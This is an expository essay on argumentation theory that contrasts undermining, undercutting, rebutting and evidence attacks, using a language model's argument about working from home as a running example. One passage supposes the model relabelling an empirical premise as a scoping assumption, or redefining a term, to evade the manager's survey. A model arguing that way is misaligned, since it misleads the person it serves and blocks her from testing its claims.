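# How attacks on premises, inferential steps and cited evidence differ

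## The parts of an argument and the places where it can be challenged

In argumentation theory, the study of how people argue for and against conclusions, an argument consists of premises, which a speaker offers as reasons, and the conclusion they are meant to support. A critic can deny a premise, question the evidence behind it, grant the premises but deny that they support the conclusion, or argue separately that the conclusion is false. Lawyers, debaters and scientific referees make all of these objections, often without distinguishing them. The difference matters because each objection requires the critic to show something different and has a different effect if it succeeds. For example, a lawyer who shows that a witness was drunk has removed a reason to believe the witness's story, but has not shown that the story is false.

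The same objections apply to arguments that a language model writes. Suppose a manager asks such a model whether the company's programmers should work from home, and the model answers:

1. A randomised trial at the travel company Ctrip found that call-centre staff performed 13% better at home.
2. The gain came from conditions that our staff would share.
3. So our software staff would be more productive at home.

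The answer is an invention, but the trial is real: Bloom, Liang and colleagues (2014), in *Does Working from Home Work?*, reported it.

### Premises, steps and evidence

Lines 1 and 2 are premises, which are statements that an argument relies on without deriving them from its other statements. Whether a statement is a premise depends on how the argument uses it. If the model derived line 2 from a survey of the staff's homes, line 2 would become an intermediate conclusion and the survey findings would replace it as premises. Line 3 is the conclusion. The word "so" marks the inferential step, which is the move from lines 1 and 2 to line 3. Longer arguments chain many steps together, and a critic can challenge any of them.

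Line 1 also refers to a trial outside the argument that the manager could look up, which is its cited evidence. Line 2 cites nothing, so it is an assumption, meaning a premise, stated or unstated, that the arguer adopts without cited support. Line 2 makes two claims. The first is about what caused the gain at Ctrip. The model could have cited a source for this claim, since Bloom and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer breaks and sick days and to a quieter place to work. The second is that the company's own staff would have the same conditions, which no trial in a Chinese call centre could establish.

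### Toulmin's layout

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought the division into premises and conclusion was too coarse. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he set out six elements, which he derived by asking what a challenger might want to know. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains them using Toulmin's own example of whether a man called Harry is a British subject. The table shows this example alongside the working-from-home argument.

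| Element | The challenger's question | Harry | Working from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What are you asserting? | Harry is a British subject | Our software staff would be more productive at home |
| Grounds (or data) | What have you got to go on? | Harry was born in Bermuda | The Ctrip result and the shared conditions |
| Warrant | How do you get there? | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | Conditions that raised output in one group of staff will generally raise it in another that shares them |
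| Backing | Why does the warrant hold? | The statutes on nationality | Not given |
| Qualifier | How strong is the step? | "Presumably" | Not given |
| Rebuttal | When would the warrant fail? | His parents were aliens, or he has become an American | Not given |

The model's three lines supply only the claim and the grounds. Even the warrant in the last column is a reconstruction.

A warrant is the general rule that licenses an inferential step. Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, argues that Toulmin did not mean it to be an unstated premise. The claim about Harry follows from his birthplace, *in accordance with* the rule about Bermudans. Because the rule is general, it licenses the same conclusion about other people born there.

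Usually several rules could license the same step. The manager's argument might rest on the warrant in the table, a narrower one about office workers, or a much broader one about whatever a randomised trial finds in any firm. When the speaker is not there to ask, Hitchcock thinks it a mistake to look for the one rule that the argument "really" assumes. It is more useful to ask whether any rule that would license the step is established. A critic who refutes one candidate may therefore still have to address others.

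The argumentation theorists van Eemeren, Grootendorst and Kruiger objected in 1984 that in practice nobody can tell grounds from warrants. Hitchcock tested this objection on 50 arguments that he drew at random from the books of a university library, and he had no difficulty separating the two in 49 of them. He was the only judge, so the result does not show whether two readers would separate them in the same way, but it does make the claim that nobody can tell them apart hard to defend.

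Backing matters to a critic because the kind of support a rule needs depends on its subject. Verheij reports Toulmin's examples: a whale will be a mammal, a Bermudan will be a Briton, and a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. The sentences look alike, but the first rests on a classification system, the second on law and the third on statistics. A critic who doubts the rule about Bermudans should read the statutes, while one who doubts the rule about working conditions would have to look at what happened in other workplaces.

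Toulmin also distinguished exceptions from grounds. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British, while the fact that his parents were not aliens only removes one way that presumption could have failed.

### Deductive and defeasible steps

Whether a critic can attack an inferential step depends on the kind of step. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) illustrates this with an example. ASPIC+ is a formal framework that builds arguments from premises and rules and defines the attacks on them. Suppose we believe that John was in Holland Park one morning and that Holland Park is in London. We can then conclude that John was in London that morning. This step is deductive, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. A critic cannot object to the step itself, and the argument can fail only if a premise is false.

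Now Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. His testimony counts against the premise that John was in Holland Park. We reply that we went jogging in the park and saw John there. This supports the premise with a further argument, which infers that John was there from the fact that we saw him. The inference is defeasible, meaning that it supports its conclusion but can fail even if its premises are true, since eyes sometimes deceive. Then we hear that the police suspect John of a robbery in the park that morning, and that Jan is his friend. Jan therefore has a reason to lie, which breaks the step from "Jan says so" to "it is so", because the rule that witnesses usually speak the truth does not cover witnesses with a motive to deceive. His motive is not evidence about where John was.

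Jan's testimony at first attacks a premise, "John was in Holland Park". Once we add the sighting, we infer that statement instead of assuming it, so the same testimony now attacks a conclusion. To classify an objection, we therefore need to know how the arguer has laid out the argument.

The epistemologist John Pollock offered a test for telling deductive steps from defeasible ones, based on what a person has to take back. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, he imagines someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. When she sees a black swan in Australia, she must withdraw the conclusion, but she can go on believing that every swan she saw earlier was white. With a deductive argument, nobody can rationally withdraw the conclusion and keep all the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* draws the distinction in terms of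 added premises, which can cancel a defeasible consequence but never a deductive one.

By this test, the step to line 3 is defeasible. Ctrip's staff may have done 13% better for reasons that apply equally to the manager's programmers, who may still get less done at home because their work, unlike answering calls, requires talking with colleagues. A manager who learned this would drop line 3 and keep lines 1 and 2.

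Toulmin believed that most arguments outside mathematics are defeasible, including some that look deductive. In his example, which Verheij repeats, all Jack's sisters have red hair and Anne is one of Jack's sisters, so Anne has red hair. If the speaker has all the sisters in view, he can look. Normally he is relying on having seen them earlier, and Anne may have dyed her hair since. The word "defeasible" comes from law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced it in the late 1940s for cases such as a contract that meets the standard definition but fails because of some exceptional circumstance.

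### The attacks

An undermining attack is an argument that a premise is false. An undercutting attack is an argument that a defeasible step does not hold in the case at hand, whether or not the conclusion is true. A rebutting attack is an argument for the opposite of a conclusion. A useful addition to these three is the evidence attack, which is a challenge to the source, sample or applicability of cited evidence. Applicability is whether evidence gathered in one setting bears on the claim it is cited for.

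A critic of the working-from-home argument might say any of the following:

- Undermining, against line 2: "Most of our staff share small flats with children or flatmates, so they would not have the quiet that Ctrip's staff had."
- Undercutting, against the step to line 3: "Quiet helps people who take calls alone, but programmers depend on one another, so a gain in the first job is no guide to the second."
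- Evidence, against the trial in line 1: "Ctrip tested only people who had volunteered to work from home, so the result may not hold for people who would rather stay in the office."
- Rebutting, against line 3: "Our software teams worked from home for three months last year and finished less than they do in the office."

Only the last speaker has given a reason to think the programmers would do worse at home. Even if the other three are all right, the programmers might still do better there for reasons missing from the model's argument. The undercutting attack also resembles a complaint about applicability, since both can depend on the difference between answering calls and writing software.

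### Names that clash

Some of the literature uses these words with other meanings. Schweimeier and Schroeder (2003), in *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*, use "undercut" for an attack on an assumption, which the vocabulary above calls undermining. They work on logic programs, sets of rules from which a computer derives conclusions. An assumption in such a program is something like "no train is coming", which the program accepts as long as it has no evidence of a train. Deriving that a train is coming undercuts an argument that relies on this assumption. Their system does not separate rules that a critic may attack from rules that she may not, so it has no separate category for attacks on inferential steps, and this left "undercut" available for attacks on assumptions.

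Epistemologists use the terms differently. *Truth, Knowledge, and Reasonable Belief*, an open textbook chapter, uses "undermining" and "undercutting" interchangeably for information that spoils a person's reason for a belief without necessarily showing the belief to be false. A student who learned the words there and then read that someone had "undermined" line 2 of the model's argument might conclude that line 2 could still be true, when the critic has, in the sense defined above, argued that it is false.

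Toulmin's term "rebuttal" can also mislead. It refers to an exception to a warrant, such as Harry's parents being foreign nationals. This exception removes the reason for calling Harry British but leaves open whether he acquired the nationality another way, so a critic who raises it is undercutting the argument rather than rebutting it.

From here on, undermining concerns premises, undercutting concerns steps and rebutting concerns conclusions, even where the source under discussion uses another word.

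### Cross-examination

The critic can ask questions as well as make statements. Cross-examination here means questioning that draws commitments from the respondent and then tests them. A commitment is a statement that the respondent has accepted and must now either defend or withdraw. A question is not yet an attack, but the answer may give the critic what she needs for one.

Caminada's *An Introduction to Formal Argumentation Theory* distinguishes Socratic dialogue from ordinary dialogue. In an ordinary dialogue, the opponent asks "why?" and the proponent answers with "because", building an argument from premises that both sides take to be true. Both end up committed to what the argument establishes. In a Socratic dialogue, the opponent builds the argument from the proponent's claim, repeatedly saying "but then you must also hold this" until the proponent has accepted something false. Only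 the proponent becomes committed along the way. In Caminada's example, a man claims that there will be tax relief and concedes one consequence after another, the last of which is that there will be no tax relief.

The manager could question the model in the same way. She might ask which conditions produced the gain at Ctrip and be told that quiet was one of them. She could then ask how many of her programmers have a quiet room at home. If the model replies that it has no information about their homes, she has shown that it has no support for the second half of line 2. To show that line 2 is false, she would still have to find out about the homes herself.

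## Challenging a premise

Suppose the manager surveys her programmers and finds that most of them share small flats with children or flatmates. She now has evidence for an undermining attack on line 2.

### Ordinary premises and axioms

Modgil and Prakken divide premises into ordinary premises, which are uncertain, and axioms, which count as certain. In their notation, an argument A undermines an argument B on φ if φ is an ordinary premise of B and Conc(A) = −φ, meaning that A concludes the negation of φ. Because φ must be an ordinary premise, no argument can undermine an axiom.

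Someone who challenges a premise has to derive its negation. Jan's report that he met John in Amsterdam contradicts "John was in Holland Park" only together with two further statements, that Holland Park is in London and that nobody is in London and Amsterdam at once. The manager's survey also needs a further assumption, but a less certain one. Crowded flats contradict line 2 only if they are noisy during working hours, when the children may be at school.

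An ordinary undermining attack also fails if the attacking argument is weaker than the premise. Modgil and Prakken make an exception for one-way conflicts, which they call contraries. In a logic program, "a train is coming" is the contrary of the default "no train is coming", so any argument for the first, however weak, defeats the second.

Modgil and Prakken leave the user of the framework "fully free" to choose which premises are axioms. She can even make an everyday fact an axiom because she does not want to discuss it. However, the framework guarantees consistent results only if the axioms and their deductive consequences do not contradict one another.

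Protecting some premises from attack is useful. Suppose we accept that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins are abnormal birds with respect to flying. We also assume by default that Tweety is a normal bird. If all three are ordinary premises, someone can use the default to argue that Tweety is not a penguin. Modgil and Prakken find this odd, since nobody doubted that he was one. Making the two accepted statements axioms protects them from this argument.

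Treating a premise as an axiom, which cannot be attacked, becomes a problem when someone disputes it. In their formal version of the Holland Park story, Modgil and Prakken include among the axioms a rule that a suspected robber's friends are not credible about events that involve him. It follows deductively that Jan is not credible. This is harmless in a textbook example, but a real Jan would want to reply that he is an honest man with a friend in trouble, and he would have no premise to attack within the framework.

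An axiom can also defeat evidence. Modgil and Prakken's guarantees depend on ranking arguments built only from axioms and deductive steps above all others. If line 2 were an axiom, the manager's survey could not refute it, and line 2 would refute whatever she inferred from the survey.

In a real dispute, one side cannot normally impose its axioms on the other. *Background*, an online survey of argumentation theory, describes a version of ASPIC+ for dialogue in which each participant has a separate set of premises. A participant who hears an argument checks it against her own premises, and she may ask for further grounds for a premise. She can therefore doubt a statement even if the model treats it as an axiom.

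### Four kinds of assumption

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) present CHAL, a system in which language models debate one another. They sort assumptions such as line 2 into four types: foundational, empirical, methodological and scoping. They list only one attack for all four types, which is to question whether an assumption has the right type and a good basis, even though the types call for quite different objections.

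A foundational assumption is a definition or a logical axiom, such as "a programmer who finishes more work in a week is more productive". A survey could not refute it, so a critic needs a counterexample, or a contradiction between the assumption and something else the arguer accepts.

Empirical assumptions concern matters of fact, such as "Our programmers have quiet homes." The arguer accepts them on the basis of evidence, even if she does not cite any. A critic can ask to see that evidence or check the facts herself.

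An analyst adopts a methodological assumption to make a question manageable. She might treat all programming tasks as equal in size when she compares how many home workers and office workers finish. Everyone knows this is false, so a critic achieves little by pointing it out. He has to show that the result depends on the assumption, for instance by weighting the tasks by size and checking whether the home workers still get more done.

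Finally, a scoping assumption limits what the inquiry covers. The model's answer covers only output, not whether programmers would resign if they had to stay in the office. This is a choice of subject, so it is neither true nor false. The critic has to argue that the omission could change the answer to the question. It could here, because the manager asked whether her programmers should work from home, and resignations bear on that.

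Giovannelli and Kent warn that an arguer can mislabel a premise to avoid the kind of attack appropriate to it. Suppose the model had written, "Assuming comparable conditions at home, our software staff would be more productive there." When the manager produces her survey, the model replies that the state of people's homes is outside the scope of its answer, so the survey is not used to test an empirical claim. The model could also avoid the test by defining "working from home" as working in a quiet room at home, so that a crowded flat does not count.

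The manager can accept the label and point out that it then follows only that programmers with quiet homes would be more productive. That does not answer her question, which was about the programmers she has.

### Definitions that are too broad or too narrow

Giovannelli and Kent count two attacks on definitions as undermining. One is that the definition is too broad and covers cases it should leave out, and the other is that it is too narrow and leaves out cases it should cover. One counterexample is enough to show either fault, but the critic must also show that the case matters to the argument.

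The word "productive" in line 3 is open to both attacks. Part of the gain at Ctrip came from employees working more time because they took fewer breaks and sick days. That part counts if "more productive" means "finishes more in a week", but a manager who cares about output per hour will find this definition too broad, since it covers people who merely work longer. If the model instead counted only finished code, the definition would be too narrow, because it would leave out the help programmers give colleagues, which might suffer when everyone is at home.

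The arguer can reply that she may use a word as she likes, which is true if she uses it consistently. If "productive" means weekly output in the premises but hourly output when the manager acts on the conclusion, the fault is in the inferential step rather than the definition, and the objection becomes an undercutting one.

Giovannelli and Kent also count it as grounds for undercutting if a definition uses the word it defines, presupposes the conclusion, or conflates two concepts. This makes sense when the definition presupposes the conclusion, since the argument then has no real inferential step, but less sense when it conflates two concepts, which seems to be much the same fault as defining a term too broadly.

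### Unstated premises

The premise a critic would most like to attack is often unstated. An argument with a missing part is called an enthymeme. Macagno and Damele (2013), in *The Dialogical Force of Implicit Premises*, explain that speakers leave out what they take for granted, and that they can do so strategically.

Line 2 shows how a critic might fill such a gap. Suppose the model had left that line out and drawn its conclusion about software staff directly from the Ctrip result. The manager wants to know what assumption that inference relies on.

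One rule is to add the weakest premise that makes the step deductively valid. That premise is always a conditional joining the stated premise to the conclusion, such as "If Ctrip's staff performed 13% better at home, then our software staff would be more productive at home." Van Eemeren and Grootendorst called it the logical minimum. *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (2010) reports that they thought it superfluous, because anyone who offers an argument already implies that the conclusion follows from the premise. They preferred a more informative premise, which they called the pragmatic optimum. In their example, a speaker says that Angie is nosy, since she is a real woman. The logical minimum is "If Angie is a real woman, then Angie is nosy", while the pragmatic optimum is "Real women are nosy", the claim most listeners would want to attack.

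*Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* argues for keeping both the general statement and the conditional, with the first as the reason for the second. Tony says that Max can fly because bats can fly. Bob replies that Max's wings are torn. Tony doesn't say that Max is a bat, but Bob accepts that he is. If the argument consists only of "Max is a bat" and "bats can fly", Bob seems to have to reject "bats can fly", though he doesn't dispute it. If the argument also contains the unstated conditional "If Max is a bat, he can fly", Bob can reject that and keep the general statement. Similarly, the manager can agree that quiet generally helps people work and still deny that the Ctrip result applies to her programmers. The drawback is that an attack on the conditional is hard to tell from an attack on the inferential step.

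A rival rule, used by Oswald (2016) in *Commitment Attribution and the Reconstruction of Arguments*, identifies the missing premise from the arguer's commitments instead of from logic. Under this rule, the manager should look at what else the model has said, or ask it. It might well answer with line 2, that the gain came from conditions that the company's staff would share. Line 2 gives a reason, which the bare conditional does not, and it claims far less than a general rule that whatever works in one firm works in another.

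Validity alone is a poor guide, because an analyst can make any argument valid by adding a conditional. *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* gives the example of a father who hears that a Mr Townsend will call again next year and concludes that the matter is important, since important matters take their time. This is a fallacy, because unimportant matters can take their time too. A careless analyst could add the premise "If important matters take their time, then this is important" and so credit the father with a valid argument.

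A premise that fills the gap in an argument also doesn't have to be one that the arguer holds. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), the researchers asked the language model DeepSeek v3.2 for premises that would lead from a given premise to a given claim, and used the same method to get premises that would make the claim false or leave it open. The model could evidently fill a gap in whichever way they asked.

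Researchers who annotate arguments in political tweets use stricter rules. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) takes the missing premise from a recognised pattern of argument and uses validity only to check that the reconstruction is complete. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) applies this method to a tweet whose unstated premise is that a vaccine causes infertility. Its annotators record a missing premise only if it is controversial. This rule also suits critics, who gain little by identifying a premise that everyone accepts.

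A critic who attributes a stronger premise to the arguer than the argument needs is attacking a straw man. Line 2 is easy to misread in this way, even when the model states it, because it does not specify the conditions. The manager might read it as "every programmer has a silent room at home" and refute it with a single noisy flat. The argument needs only something like "most of our programmers would have more quiet at home than in the office". Her survey is also evidence against that weaker premise, but it does not disprove it, because an open-plan office may be louder than a shared flat.

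According to *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Dan Levi argued in 1995 that premises seem to be missing only because analysts insist on setting out arguments as premises and conclusions. The manager could indeed skip writing a premise for the model and just ask what a call centre has to do with programmers. But if she wants to say that the model's argument depends on a false unstated premise, she has to state that premise.

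### Acceptability and the regress of support

A critic can object to a premise without claiming that it is false. Many informal logicians use a test from Ralph Johnson and Tony Blair, who published the textbook *Logical Self-Defense* in 1977 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informal Logic*). Under this test, an argument's premises must be relevant, acceptable and sufficient. Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, notes that each criterion has a matching fallacy, and the one for acceptability is "problematic premise". Trudy Govier counts a premise as acceptable if it is "reasonable for the person to whom the argument is addressed to accept" it (discussed in Allen 2013).

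Line 2 fails this test even if it is true, because the manager has no reason to trust the model's claim about her programmers' homes.

*Designing Premises* (2002) lists two competitors to acceptability: truth and acceptance. Truth is a demanding standard, and a premise can meet it by luck, as when the model guesses correctly about the homes. Acceptance, roughly what the audience believes, is too lax, since audiences believe many false things. Acceptability falls between them, but a false premise can meet it if the audience has good reason to believe it. By 2000, Johnson himself required truth as well. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair looked back after 30 years and kept all three of the original criteria, but in "much-modified roles".

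A premise that fails the test needs support from further premises. The manager can ask for evidence that quiet raised output at Ctrip, and the model cites Bloom and colleagues. She asks how they knew, it cites their data, and she asks why she should trust the data. If she keeps asking, the answers must go on forever, return to an earlier claim, or end in an unsupported one. The ancient sceptics used this trilemma to argue for suspending judgement.

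Foundationalists accept the last option. As Giovannelli and Kent summarise the view, justified beliefs ultimately rest on basic beliefs that need no further justification. A programmer's belief that she can hear her neighbour's drill is plausibly basic. But beliefs this safe contain very little information, and it takes many defeasible steps to get from hearing a drill to a claim about productivity.

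Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the rest of what a person believes, so support doesn't have to run back to a last premise. The manager might trust her survey because it agrees with the staff's addresses and with the noise she hears on video calls. The usual objection is that a set of beliefs can fit together and still be false.

On a dialectical account, by contrast, the arguer has to support a premise when the other party challenges it, and the regress stops at a statement that they both accept. *Background* quotes Nicholas Rescher, who called dialectic "a mechanism of rational validation" for factual knowledge. The dialectical account is closest to how people actually argue. If the manager accepts the published results from Ctrip, the model does not have to defend them.

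Two people can agree on something false. Govier's test partly guards against this, because its standard is what the manager could reasonably accept, not merely what she does accept. But the test requires an account of what makes acceptance reasonable, which foundationalists and coherentists were trying to give. The agreement also lasts only until one party withdraws it, and whether a bare "why?" is enough to reopen the matter depends on who has the burden of proof.

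## Challenging the inferential step

A critic can accept every premise of an argument and still object to the step from those premises to the conclusion. In Pollock's standard example, an object looks red, which is normally a good reason to believe that it is red. Then you learn that a red light is shining on it, and that red light can make things look red when they are not. You should no longer conclude that the object is red, even though it still looks red. You also have no reason to think it is another colour, since red things look red in red light too.

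### Pollock's definitions

Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, calls a reason that supports its conclusion only defeasibly a prima facie reason. Considerations that defeat such a reason are defeaters, and he defines two kinds. If P is a prima facie reason for Q, then:

- a rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q;
- an undercutting defeater is a reason for denying that P would not be true unless Q were true.

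In the example, P is "this looks red" and Q is "this is red". You would ordinarily assume that the object would not look red unless it were red, but the red light gives you a reason to doubt that. It does so only because the light is on and red light can change how things look. If either were false, your original reason would be as strong as before.

Pollock later defined an undercutting defeater more simply as a reason to believe that, in the present circumstances, the premises do not guarantee the conclusion. If we take "guarantee" literally, this definition is too easy for a critic to meet. The premises of a defeasible step never guarantee its conclusion, so every such step would already be undercut. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, keeps the word "guarantee" but adds that these defeaters are reasons to deny that the premises even strongly support the conclusion, which is the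 standard a critic should have to meet.

Pollock's other example adds testimony to his case of the white swans. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some swans are not white, which is a rebutting defeater for your belief that all of them are. Then Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. You lose your reason to believe Herbert, though you still believe that he said some swans are not white. You have learned nothing about swans from Simon, because an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

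The example also shows that rebutting works in both directions, while undercutting does not. Your observations count against Herbert's claim, just as his claim counts against your generalisation. Neither your observations nor Herbert's claim counts against what Simon said.

### Naming the rule

Modgil and Prakken build undercutting into ASPIC+ by letting the user name each defeasible rule. A function n assigns to a rule r a sentence n(r), which means that r is applicable. An argument for ¬n(r), the denial of that sentence, attacks the step that uses r. With ⇒ for a defeasible step, we can write the red-light case as two rules:

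- r₁: this looks red ⇒ this is red
- r₂: a red light is shining on this ⇒ ¬n(r₁)

Given that a red light is shining, r₂ leads to the conclusion that r₁ does not apply. r₂ does not refer to the object's colour.

The attack is itself an argument, so someone can attack it in turn. Modgil and Prakken give an abstract example in which one chain of rules leads through t to the conclusion that the rule p ⇒ q does not apply, and another chain leads to ¬t. In the red-light case, the equivalent would be a reply that the power is off, so no light can be shining.

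The manager's undercutting attack on the working-from-home argument has the same form. She argues that the model's rule about shared conditions does not apply to people whose work depends on one another. She can still use the rule for people who answer telephones.

The function n is partial, so some defeasible rules may have no name, and nobody can undercut a step that uses an unnamed rule. Modgil and Prakken allow this because a user may want to protect certain steps. This raises the same worry as axioms do. If the model's rule had no name, the manager's objection would be just as strong, but she could not state it inside the framework.

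### Invalid steps and exceptions

"That doesn't follow" is an ambiguous complaint. The critic may mean that a supposedly deductive step is invalid, so its premises could be true and its conclusion false. Or she may mean that a step which normally holds has an exception in this case. People often confuse these two objections, although each requires the critic to show something quite different.

When a speaker offers an argument as a proof, a critic can show that its pattern is invalid by giving another argument with the same pattern, true premises and a false conclusion. For example, a speaker might argue that everyone with a quiet home gets more done there and Priya gets more done at home, so Priya has a quiet home. The critic can reply that, by the same reasoning, all dogs are mammals and this cat is a mammal, so this cat is a dog. The critic needs no information about Priya, who may well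 have a quiet home. A critic can also use a counterexample to expose the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of the evidence given innocence with the chance of innocence given the evidence.

A counterexample must share every feature that the original argument relies on. Otherwise, a critic can make any argument look invalid by describing its pattern too loosely. For example, "Priya has a quiet flat, so she has a flat" is valid, but it also fits the pattern "P, so Q", for which anyone can invent a counterexample.

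A critic who claims an exception must know something about the particular case. Suppose I conclude that it is ten o'clock because my watch shows ten. To undercut this step, you need a reason to think that my watch has stopped or is running slow. Pointing out that watches sometimes stop is not enough, since I knew that when I drew the conclusion.

So it is a mistake to dismiss a defeasible argument because it is invalid. Pollock's generalisation from white swans is invalid, and so is every other generalisation from a sample to unseen cases. He describes the tradition that good reasoning must be deductively valid as "thoroughly discredited". Someone who says "presumably" has not claimed validity, so proving her argument invalid does not weaken it. Even against someone who did claim validity, the charge has less effect than it seems to, because she can make a weaker claim instead. Priya's colleague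 can say that a quiet home would explain why Priya gets so much done, and offer this as a reason instead of a proof. The cat is then irrelevant, and the critic needs some fact about Priya.

A critic cannot undercut a valid step. By Pollock's definition, undercutting requires a reason to think that the premises might be true in this case without the conclusion being true. If the step is valid, that is impossible, whatever else we learn.

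Some cases are hard for this claim. *Dispossessing Defeat* discusses Jane, who works out by deductive reasoning how much money she owes her friend Olga. In examples of this type, the reasoner then gets misleading grounds for doubting her reasoning. It seems that Jane should now hesitate, even if her calculation is faultless. *Dispossessing Defeat* explains such cases as ones in which the reasoner has lost access to her reason. I would put the point in terms of who may still use the calculation. Perhaps Jane should not rely on it until she has checked it, but Olga, who has already checked it, can keep relying on it.

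### Other common faults

Circularity differs from other faults in an inference because the conclusion does follow from the premise. Suppose the model's argument is that programmers get more done at home because their output rises when they leave the office. The reason restates the conclusion, and any statement follows from itself. So although Giovannelli and Kent count circularity as grounds for undercutting, strictly there is nothing to undercut. The manager objects instead that anyone who doubts the conclusion has the same doubts about the premise, so the argument cannot persuade her.

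Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses. For example, someone might argue that programmers at home are free from interruptions, that people who are free from interruptions get more done, and that programmers therefore get more done at home. The first premise is plausible if "interruptions" means interruptions by colleagues, but the second needs the word to cover children and deliveries as well. If the word keeps one meaning throughout, the step is valid and the critic should attack whichever premise is false on that meaning. If the meaning shifts, the step is invalid. Neither objection is an undercutting attack. In a defeasible argument, however, the critic can undercut a step that relies on two senses of a word, such as an inference from higher weekly output to higher hourly output. A weekly gain is some evidence of an hourly one, but not if the staff worked longer hours.

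An alternative explanation of the same data is the clearest case of undercutting. Suppose a software team finished more work after it started working from home, and the manager infers that being at home helped. A colleague points out that the company abolished most of its meetings in the same month. This gives her a reason to doubt that output would have stayed flat if home working hadn't raised it. It doesn't rebut her conclusion, because being at home may have helped too. As with the red light, the colleague needs two claims, that the company did abolish the meetings and that abolishing meetings can raise output. A critic who says only that "something else" might explain the figures has supplied neither claim.

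Overgeneralisation can run from a sample to a whole population or from a population to one of its members. If you have seen swans only in Europe, that undercuts your generalisation that all swans are white, whereas a black swan rebuts it. Pollock describes the statistical syllogism, which runs from population to member: this is an A, and an A is very probably a B, so this is a B. For example, most of the staff do better at home, and Priya is on the staff, so Priya will do better at home. If she has just had a baby, what is true of most staff is a poor guide to her. The baby is also a reason to think she will do worse at home, and McGrath notes that the same information can undercut and rebut at once.

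Finally, an argument can move from facts to a norm, as in "The programmers would get more done at home, so they should work there." As a deduction this is invalid, because the premise contains no claim about what anyone should do. The model can repair it by adding that the company should do whatever raises output, but that premise is easy to attack. It could instead treat higher output as a defeasible reason for the policy, which makes undercutting possible. If clients pay the company by the hour, finishing more in an hour may bring it no benefit, which undercuts the inference from output to policy. If half the programmers would resign, that is a rebuttal, because it is a separate reason against the policy.

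Pollock claimed that rebutting and undercutting defeaters are enough to describe all defeat. *Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) objects that they omit some important ways of attacking arguments. Both can be right, because Pollock was describing how a good prima facie reason loses its force, and an invalid proof or a circular argument never supplied such a reason.

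### Does the believer need a view about her own reasons?

Pollock's definition of an undercutting defeater mentions the premises, the conclusion and the connection between them, but not what the believer thinks her belief rests on. Sturgeon argues in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* that this is a serious omission.

In Sturgeon's main example, a woman tastes some milk to check whether it has gone off and decides it is fine. Like most people, she relies more on smell than on taste, but she believes that smell plays no part. Someone she trusts then tells her that her nose is blocked and that she is prone to random hallucinations of smell. On reflection, she denies that her experience of the milk, including its smell, was due to the milk's being fine. On a simple reading of Pollock, this denial should undercut her belief that the milk is fine. Sturgeon thinks she can rationally keep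 that belief because, as far as she knows, smell played no part in her judgment.

McGrath objects that the woman in this version also tasted the milk, and nothing she has heard casts doubt on her sense of taste, so she still has some reason to trust the experience as a whole. He therefore changes the example so that she relies entirely on smell but thinks she relies entirely on taste. He agrees with Sturgeon that her belief survives.

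Sturgeon also argues that Pollock's definition misses some cases of undercutting. Someone with her eyes shut assumes, for no reason, that the way things are does not explain how they look. She then opens her eyes, sees something red and believes that it is red. Sturgeon says that the assumption undercuts this belief, although she has no reason of the kind Pollock requires. This example is less persuasive because it lets a groundless assumption defeat a good reason, and McGrath thinks that Casullo, another of Sturgeon's critics, has answered it convincingly.

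To explain the milk example, Sturgeon borrows a burglar from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. The burglar intends to look at a house and break in only if it has no alarm. Before he looks, he thinks he is much more likely to break in if there is no alarm than if there is one. Then he looks and seems to see an alarm. After that, whether the alarm is really there makes no difference to what he expects to do, because it could only affect his decision through what he saw. To revise his expectations this way, he must have registered that his belief about the alarm came from looking. Sturgeon thinks we keep track of where our beliefs come from all the time, and that undercutting depends on it.

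Sturgeon proposes that learning that a source is untrustworthy undercuts a belief if and only if the believer accepts a strong link between the belief and that source, whether or not the belief really came from there. Rebutting defeaters do not depend on the believer accepting such a link, so on his account undercutting and rebutting work in fundamentally different ways.

Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, denies that Pollock's account is too strong or too weak, and says that Sturgeon's is both. McGrath quotes his argument against the supposed difference between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Suppose that one source supports P and another supports not-P to the same degree. Either the second source defeats the first by itself, or it does so only if the person also believes that the two are equally strong. If she must believe this, then rebutting also requires a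 belief about one's reasons, and the contrast with undercutting disappears. If she need not, Casullo sees no ground for requiring a belief about one's reasons in the case of undercutting.

This challenges Sturgeon's view but does not refute it, since he can cite the milk taster as his reason for treating the two differently. McGrath adds an objection, which he credits to Juan Comesaña, that undercutting was supposed to attack the connection between a belief and its actual ground, whereas Sturgeon's version concerns only what the believer takes the ground to be. If the milk taster heard that her sense of taste was faulty, Sturgeon would have to say that this undercut her belief, although she never used taste. McGrath calls this "higher-order defeat", meaning a reason to think that one's belief has an unreliable basis. It seems right to treat it as separate from undercutting.

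The milk taster is mistaken about the basis of her belief. Someone with no view about the basis would be a better test, and Sturgeon's pollster could be such a person. She surveys 1,000 Texan voters at random, finds that 87% say they will vote Republican, and infers that roughly 87% of Texans will. She then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. (Suppose she believes this, although a thousand fair coins would almost never give that result.) McGrath points out that she may have no belief about what her forecast rests on. By Sturgeon's rule, the news about the coins would then not undermine her forecast, and she could keep it even though it rests on coin flips.

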